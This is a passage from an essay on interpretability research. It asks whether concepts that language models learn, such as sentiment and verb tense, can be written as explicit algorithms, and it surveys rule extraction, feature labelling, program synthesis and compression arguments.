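These figures measure each classifier's accuracy, not how often the two agreed, but they imply that the rules and the network gave the same answer for between 82 and 91 per cent of the Yelp reviews and between 64 and 89 per cent of the film sentences. On the film sentences, the rules were less accurate than Naive Bayes with simple word counts, which scored 82.6 per cent without a network.

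The phrases are sensible. "Hidden gem" and "definitely come back again" indicate a favourable Yelp review, and "pretentious mess" an unfavourable film review. The errors resemble those of hand-written rules. One critic called a premise "a great subject for a movie" before complaining that Hollywood had wasted it, and the rules classified this as favourable. They also classified a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess" as unfavourable because of the word "mess". The network classified both correctly, so it had learned something about how phrases combine that a ranked list leaves out.

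### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules inside a language model, GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head, then tried to predict when each of its features would be active from features of the head's input. They define three kinds of rule:

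- **Skip-gram rules** activate a feature when one item occurs somewhere before another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" might promote "English".
- **Absence rules** suppress a feature. If the city is Montreal, "English" should become less likely.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often an item occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than another.

The rules come from the head's weights. One number gives how strongly the current token attends to an earlier item, and another gives how much that item adds to the output feature. For example, one feature in the first layer is active at the "com" in a web address. The head attends from "com" to the colon and slashes earlier in the address, which add 0.119 to the feature. But "com" attends even more strongly to "twitter", which adds −0.007. Because a head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, attention to "twitter"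 leaves less for the slashes, and this suppresses the feature. Someone who looked only at texts where the feature is active would probably label it "web addresses" and miss the exception.

Such exceptions are common. The paper reports that over a quarter of first-layer features have a suppressing item in one place, and over a third in another. The share rises in later layers. When the researchers added the suppressing word to the start of a text one to four times, the feature weakened with each copy. They found only a few counting rules, including one for a feature that tends to be stronger when "games" has occurred several times.

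With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs for each head. Friedman and colleagues narrowed these to 10,000 for each output feature, ranked them by estimated importance, and predicted that the feature would be active whenever at least one of the top-ranked pairs was present. They tested 100 features from each of the model's 144 heads. Some features needed only one rule, such as "if" followed later by "then". The researchers conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well.

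The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it at all. Near misses, such as an address containing "twitter", would rarely turn up among the random texts, so, as the researchers acknowledge, a rule that was too broad could still score well.

Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules predicted them less accurately. Concise rules also fail when a feature depends on several interactions at once, such as which words occur and how far apart they are, or when a head spreads its attention over many tokens.

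Later layers pose a further problem, because their input features are no longer close to single words. Suppose a middle layer had the rule "a past-tense verb, then 'and', promotes another past-tense verb". This would explain how tense passes from one word to another, but not how the model detects that the first verb is past. A complete explanation would also need rules for that feature and for the features it depends on, all the way back to the tokens. Feed-forward layers, which these rules leave out, help compute those features. The circuits for sentiment in GPT-2 and for grammatical number in Pythia also start from learned word vectors that already distinguish "great" from "terrible" and "men" from "man".

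### A label is not an algorithm

Most features have no extracted rules, only a short description in English. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) outlines the usual procedure. A language model receives sample texts that activate a feature to different degrees and describes what they have in common in 10 to 20 tokens. To test the description, a model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts, and researchers compare these predictions with the actual activations.

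If a feature is labelled "past tense" and the predictions made from that label are perfect, the label is right, but it does not explain how to recognise the past tense. The model making the predictions can already recognise that "went" is past and that "cut" might be. Someone who knew no English could not use the label, but they could run the binary addition program without knowing what addition is.

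Labels are far from perfect in practice. In AxBench, dictionary entries chosen by their labels were much worse at detecting concepts than entries chosen using labelled examples.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which two models from different developers judge each other's descriptions. Some test texts activate a similar feature but not the one being described, which should expose descriptions that are too broad. Language models still do the judging, however, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that features come with no correct description to check against and that several models may agree only because they share a bias. They built a tool that helps people sort the failures in a set of 16,384 features. Sometimes the description misses a shared word ending or topic, and sometimes the feature has no coherent pattern to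 describe.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to make labels more precise by writing them in a structured language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches every form of a word, and a "field" matches any word in a category, such as colours. Labels can also combine these or restrict them to a context, such as politics. On features from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, the structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary English ones and usually shorter.

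Only the symbols are explicit the way a computer program is. A computer can search for "walked", but to apply a field called "past-tense verbs" it needs a list of those verbs or a model that recognises them. Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write and apply the labels.

### Code in place of attention heads

Running code in place of part of the network would be a more demanding test of an explanation. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this for attention heads in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They showed a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of which tokens a head attends to, and asked it for a Python function that predicts this from the text alone. They produced one program for each head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The 1,664 programs cost about $150 in total.

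They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention pattern:

overlap = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

If a head gives 70 per cent of its attention to the previous token and 30 per cent to the first, a program that gives everything to the previous token scores 0.7 / (1 + 0.3) = 0.54. The researchers then matched each head with the best program from the whole collection, usually one written for a different head. The average overlap was 79 per cent for the Llama model. For GPT-2 it was 69 per cent in the main text but 61 per cent in the appendix.

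Next, they replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads in the three models other than BERT raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a 16 per cent rise adds a penalty of about 0.2 bits per token. They tested this on simple stories like those used to write the programs. On question-answering tests, the models lost little accuracy with 30 to 40 per cent of their heads replaced.

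The question-answering result is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of these heads contributed little. In GPT-2, deleting the heads worked almost as well as replacing them with programs until about half were gone. Many of the programs simply attend to the first token. The perplexity results are better evidence, since replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama.

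These programs are closer to explicit algorithms than labels are, but they determine only where a head attends and don't compute tense or sentiment. The information the head moves still comes from learned weights, so even a perfect program for the head that attends to the comma after "John hates parties" would not explain how the comma came to represent John's attitude. Some programs may also not be fully explicit, because the language model that wrote them could use spaCy, a software library whose standard English parser is itself a trained network.

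## Why do these concepts resist being written as algorithms?

A linear probe can extract sentiment from a language model's activation with one dot product, but nobody has written a short program that extracts it as well from text. The probe's task is easier because the model has already done most of the computation by turning the words into an activation.

### Reading a concept and computing it

We can count this work for Llama 3 8B, which has about 8 billion weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 feed-forward neurons. Each head works with vectors of 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) notes that the heads share eight sets of the vectors that describe earlier tokens, so two of the four attention tables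 each produce only 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers.

| Part of one layer | Weights |
| --- | --- |
| Attention | 4,096 × (4,096 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 4,096) = 42 million |
| Feed-forward | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 = 176 million |
| Total | 218 million |

Each of these weights takes part in one multiplication per token. A probe on layer 16 needs 4,096 multiplications. Computing the activation it reads takes 16 × 218 million, or about 3.5 billion, roughly 850,000 times as many. For a 20-token sentence, the total is about 70 billion.

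The probe isn't an explicit algorithm for sentiment, even though you could check the arithmetic on its 4,096 weights by hand, because its input is an activation that only the network can supply.

The number of multiplications overstates the difficulty in one respect, because the same multiplications also compute everything else the activation contains. Simple methods can also handle many cases without them. Probes for tense did well on Llama's initial token vectors, which require only a lookup, and Suvanto's weighted sum of words and phrases classified most film reviews correctly. The layers matter most for the cases these methods get wrong.

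Even a concept with an exact definition takes a lot of computation when a model has to guess whether it applies. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 simple parts, and estimates that 205 of them matter at a typical token. The paper's map of how the model predicts the closing bracket after "< u" contains 162 parts. A programmer could match brackets in a few lines of code, but the model's task is harder because "<" can also mean "less than" and nothing in the text shows where the expression will end. The model gave ">" a probability of 12 per cent after "< u" and 55 per cent after "< u , v".

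### Many weak cues

Short programs may fail because sentiment depends on many cues, each nearly useless alone. Suppose each cue points to the right answer 55 per cent of the time, and the cues err independently. A majority vote of 11 cues is then right 63 per cent of the time, of 101 cues 84 per cent, and of 401 cues 98 per cent. Real cues overlap, so each additional one helps less than this. But the example shows why people who list the words that seem important, as the students did for Pang and colleagues, leave out most of the evidence.

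Weak cues seem to explain much of the problem, but not all of it. If they explained all of it, a weighted sum with enough training data should match a neural network. Even with millions of extra reviews, Suvanto's classifier stayed four points below the best published neural result, though the comparison is rough because the two learned from different data.

A weighted sum is also an algorithm, and anyone can follow its steps, but its weights can be hard to understand. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) notes that when a linear model has many correlated inputs, an input that ought to count in favour of an answer can receive a negative weight. Suppose a classifier counts both "bad" and "not bad", and "bad" has a weight of −2. Every review with "not bad" also contains "bad", so if the phrase should add 0.5 to the score, its own weight has to be 2.5. That weight makes "not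 bad" look like strong praise, but 2 of the 2.5 only cancels the weight on "bad". The article concludes that with large sets of correlated inputs, linear models may be no easier to interpret than deep networks.

This explanation hardly applies to verb forms, because one or two words usually settle them.

### Exceptions without a natural end

Another explanation is that every rule needs exceptions, and those exceptions need their own exceptions. For example, "not" reverses "good", except in "not only good". A list of exceptions might be manageable if a few kinds covered most cases. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 kinds, and that the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Rules for the 100 most common kinds would then cover 53 per cent of the exceptional sentences. Rules for the 1,000 most common would cover 76 per cent, because each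 new rule would cover fewer sentences than the one before.

Suvanto's correction rules for part-of-speech labels fixed few errors in new sentences. But a short table handles irregular past forms, and a new verb such as "google" almost always takes the regular ending. Rules work less well for finding which words form the verb in a long sentence, where the tool by Ramm and colleagues still made errors with 32 rules.

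### Facts about the world

Third, the answer may depend on something the text doesn't state. The clearest evidence is Claude's response to the two Tylenol messages that differed only in the dose. A program that counts emotive words must give both messages the same score. Telling them apart requires knowing how much Tylenol is dangerous. The faint praise for a cinema's popcorn and the train that leaves at noon raise the same problem.

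A program could store such facts in a table, which would make the program longer but not unreadable. It would also have to work out which facts matter for a given sentence. A table entry for popcorn isn't enough to show why praising the popcorn insults the film, because that also depends on knowing that people who liked a film would normally mention something better.

### Boundaries fixed by usage

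The last explanation is that sentiment has no definition for a program to implement. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common and found no single shared property, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people also treat some members of a category as better examples than others. For example, a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin.

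Sentiment fits this description. An enthusiastic recommendation is a typical favourable text, but "a solid film for its budget" is less clearly favourable. People disagree about such cases, as Hutto and Gilbert's raters did.

However, a concept without a definition can still have an algorithm. A program can compare each new case with typical ones. If μ_fav and μ_unf are the average activations of favourable and unfavourable texts, the rule "choose the nearer average" is the same as calling a text favourable when

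x·(μ_fav − μ_unf) > (‖μ_fav‖² − ‖μ_unf‖²) / 2

A difference-of-means probe with a threshold can classify sentiment using examples that people have labelled, without a definition of sentiment. But it works because the network has already placed similar opinions near each other, and nobody has written down how to do that from text.

The explanations apply very differently to the three concepts:

| Explanation | Verb form | Time of the event | Sentiment |
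| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many weak cues | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Endless exceptions | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| Facts about the world | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Boundaries fixed by usage | No, once grammarians agree on the categories | Rarely | Yes |

The dispute over "will" is about what to call a grammatical form, so a programmer can settle it by choosing a label. For sentiment, the most serious obstacle seems to be its dependence on facts about the world. We can handle weak cues with a weighted sum, exceptions with a long list and vague boundaries with labelled examples, but we have no similar method for picking out the relevant facts.

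### The case for a hidden program

These explanations show why people have failed to write the program, which is different from showing that none exists. Segerie and Bushnaq (2023), in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, debated this question at a meeting of the LessWrong forum. Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on splitting up the 67-million-parameter model, argued as follows:

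1. Neural networks work on data they have never seen, even when they have more weights than training examples.
2. A function that keeps fitting new data must be simple, in the sense that it has a description shorter than the data.
3. The algorithm inside the network therefore has a description shorter than its weights.
4. That description looks like an algorithm that one can run step by step.

Bushnaq imagined fitting a polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has parameters, to text from the internet. The polynomial would fail on any new text because its coefficients would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 works on new text, so Bushnaq concluded that it must contain something simpler. Bushnaq expects researchers to discover unknown algorithms for language in such models, and eventually to write a language model in Python without training one. Bushnaq calls the fourth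 step a "leap of faith".

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied that linguists have worked on the structure of language for a long time and their descriptions are still incomplete. Any definition of an everyday concept has counterexamples, as does the definition of a human being as a "featherless biped". Segerie also cited a study of how GPT-2 chooses between two names, such as John and Mary, at the end of a sentence. The description of the circuit that makes this one choice was very large, but it didn't account for all of the model's performance.

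Bushnaq agreed that almost no published work had truly reverse-engineered a network, with modular addition as the likely exception, but blamed the methods. Looking for the meaning of a single neuron, Bushnaq argued, is like asking which transistor in a laptop belongs to the web browser. Researchers would need to study different units, which they could find without knowing in advance what the program does.

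Segerie also suggested that a chess program might memorise many endgames, in which case they would have no short description. Bushnaq answered that stored facts are the easy part, because one can treat them as a database and study the rest separately, and that the hard part is how the model selects which facts to look up and when. The popcorn example raises the same difficulty, so the two sides disagree more about whether the problem has a neat solution than about where it lies.

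Segerie's point about definitions concerns what people have managed to write, so it doesn't refute Bushnaq. A trained network is a finite procedure for recognising fuzzy concepts. It is still an open question whether any procedure exists between rules short enough to read and networks that work well.

### From "shorter" to "readable"

Step 1 does not describe current language models well. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 128,000 and takes 17 bits to write out, so the raw data come to about 255 trillion bits. The weights take 16 bits each, or about 128 billion bits in total, roughly 1/2,000 of the data. The weights are therefore already a short description compared with the data, so such a model could generalise even if nobody could compress its weights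 any further.

Bushnaq's better evidence comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. If a weight can vary without changing the predictions, a description needn't specify it precisely. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, show that the number of bits needed to keep the added error below ε is roughly

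λ × log₂(1/ε)

where λ, the learning coefficient, measures how much freedom the weights have. In an ordinary model with two weights, λ is 1. If one of the weights has no effect, λ is ½, and with a more complicated kind of redundancy it can be ¼. For ε = 1/256, these models need 8, 4 and 2 bits.

They tested the idea on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by rounding the weights to progressively fewer values. Over much of training, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated learning coefficient. This makes Step 3 plausible even for models with plenty of data. But the models became harder to compress as training went on, so learning seems to use some of the spare precision in the weights.

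A theorem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a network whose weights have a short description must generalise well. Bushnaq needs the converse, that a network which generalises must have a short description. The theorem covers networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, and the experiments used image classifiers. Yang and colleagues describe this style of reasoning about large networks as still under debate.

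Their method also shows that a short description of a network can be unreadable. A sender and a receiver start with the same images, the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, the receiver trains the network on all the labels so far, and the sender uses the resulting predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits. Once the receiver has all the labels, it can train an exact copy of the sender's network. If the labels took 700 bits in total, and the finished network could have encoded them in 100, the 600 extra bits measure how much the network had to learn. These bits describe the network only in the sense that they allow someone to train it again, and they contain no rules that a person could read.

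The size of these models is also an obstacle. Compressing each of Llama's 8 billion weights to a single bit would still leave a gigabyte, or about 400,000 pages of text. A commenter on the transcript of *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* similarly objected that reducing a trillion effective parameters to 100 million would still leave far too many for people to comprehend. Segerie said during the debate that nothing in the argument guarantees a description people can understand.

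Bushnaq's later research supports the first half of this argument more than the second. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their method eight times as many parts, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that the parts reflect the network's own structure, since other methods produce ever narrower features when allowed more. But running the model with only the parts that mattered for each token made its predictions about as bad as they had been after 12 per cent of training. The maps of individual predictions show which parts influence which others, but they can't be used to compute the model's output without the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained the computation. They also leave open what kind of description should be short, because a computation can use few weights without being simple.

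### Rules that are not stored anywhere

People who search for a network's rules assume that it contains them in some form. The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned the equivalent assumption about minds in *Styles of Mental Representation*. A system can behave in line with a rule that it doesn't represent. For example, a chess program may choose one move over another because that move had a better average result in a search through thousands of continuations. We can predict the choice, but no single part of the program contains the reason for it.

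A sentiment program can behave as if it follows a rule that it doesn't contain. Suppose it halves its running score before adding the value of each new emotive word (+1 or −1). For "The cast is excellent and the idea is brilliant, but the film is terrible", the score goes from 1 to 1.5 and then to −0.25, so the program correctly answers "unfavourable". A rule that the final verdict counts most, or that "but" introduces the real opinion, would give the same answer, yet the program contains neither rule and ignores the word "but". We can trace this behaviour to the halving because the program is so small, but in a network with billions of weights, similar behaviour could come from many small effects that nobody would recognise as a rule.

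This is a problem for the strong feature hypothesis, the view that a network's whole computation runs through directions that people can understand one at a time. On that view, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. But saying that a model recognises sentiment with a sentiment feature doesn't explain how that feature gets its value. Explaining each feature by another feature would never end, so at some point the explanation has to describe a computation instead. Some of the quantities in that computation may also mean nothing in isolation. For example, a program can depend on a variable that counts how often it has repeated a step, even though that variable corresponds to nothing in the text.

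The argument doesn't weaken the evidence for a sentiment direction, because it concerns the steps that lead up to the direction. It also shows only what is possible, though two earlier results may be real examples. OLMo2's choice of tenses seemed to imply a fixed present year, and researchers found no lasting record in Claude of characters' hidden moods. In both cases, the representation might instead exist in a form that the methods missed.

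### Would a symbolic program be easier to read?

Converting a language model into an ordinary program with variables and rules might not make it easier to understand, according to *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post from the same forum. Its example is a textbook model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make the pavement wet. The model seems easy to understand because its variables have names like "rain" and "sprinkler". Replacing those names with random strings would not change the model's behaviour, but we would no longer know what it was about. Matching the variables to things in the world is the same problem that researchers face with neurons.

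A commenter on the post objects that size also matters. If a symbolic program needs 5 unnamed parameters and a network needs 5,000 for the same task, the program is clearly easier to understand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the program is still smaller, but people can't understand either one.

Others point out that people understand large symbolic systems, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software, well enough to maintain them. But programmers built these systems piece by piece and knew what each variable was for when they created it. Nobody would have that knowledge of a program extracted from a network. Even in the program for binary addition, researchers had to recognise that one variable was the carry. They could recognise it because they already knew how to add, but for sentiment they would have no familiar procedure to compare the program with.

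### Checking a model without a reference program

For English verb forms, researchers can compare a model's answers with those of a rule-based program, or generate as many correctly labelled sentences as they like. For sentiment they have only people's judgements of particular texts. If a model agrees with people on 300 randomly chosen texts, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 per cent, because

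0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This holds only for texts drawn from the same source. Michaud and colleagues could prove that their program adds all binary numbers correctly, but nobody can prove that a program identifies sentiment correctly without a definition of sentiment.

The choice of texts can also change what a direction seems to mean. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people labelled directions in BERT by looking at the texts that activated them most. They gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. A label for a sentiment direction therefore needs testing on several kinds of text, including some that the researchers didn't use to find the direction.

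Sharkey and colleagues describe tools that convert simple programs into network weights. Because researchers know the original program, they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. However, this tests the method only on concepts that someone could program. A method's success on sorting or bracket matching may be little evidence that it works on sentiment, where the difficulty comes from facts and vague boundaries that these programs don't involve.

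Researchers can still write partial rules for sentiment, even though nobody can specify the sentiment of every review. Replacing the director's name with another unknown name shouldn't change a review's sentiment, but replacing "I loved it" with "I hated it" usually should. Each rule compares two versions of a text, so researchers can apply it without knowing the sentiment of either. A direction that fails many of these tests is tracking something other than sentiment, though passing them doesn't rule out errors the rules don't cover.

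Sharkey and colleagues also recommend judging an explanation by whether it predicts the effects of changing the network and whether it beats simpler methods at a practical task. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this by rewriting one part of the weights by hand so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o". The edit worked, but retraining a few added parameters on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. With only ten examples, the retraining disturbed unrelated text more than the edit did. The researchers had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, so this was a favourable case.

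In the same project, test results depended on how the researchers chose which parts of the model to remove. If their account of a prediction is right, removing any combination of the supposedly irrelevant parts should leave the output almost unchanged. Removing random combinations did fairly little damage. But when an algorithm searched for the most harmful combination, the damage grew from 0.8 after 20 search steps to 40 after 320, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that an explanation has to pass every such test, since a search can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they have no firm answer yet on how much it should withstand.
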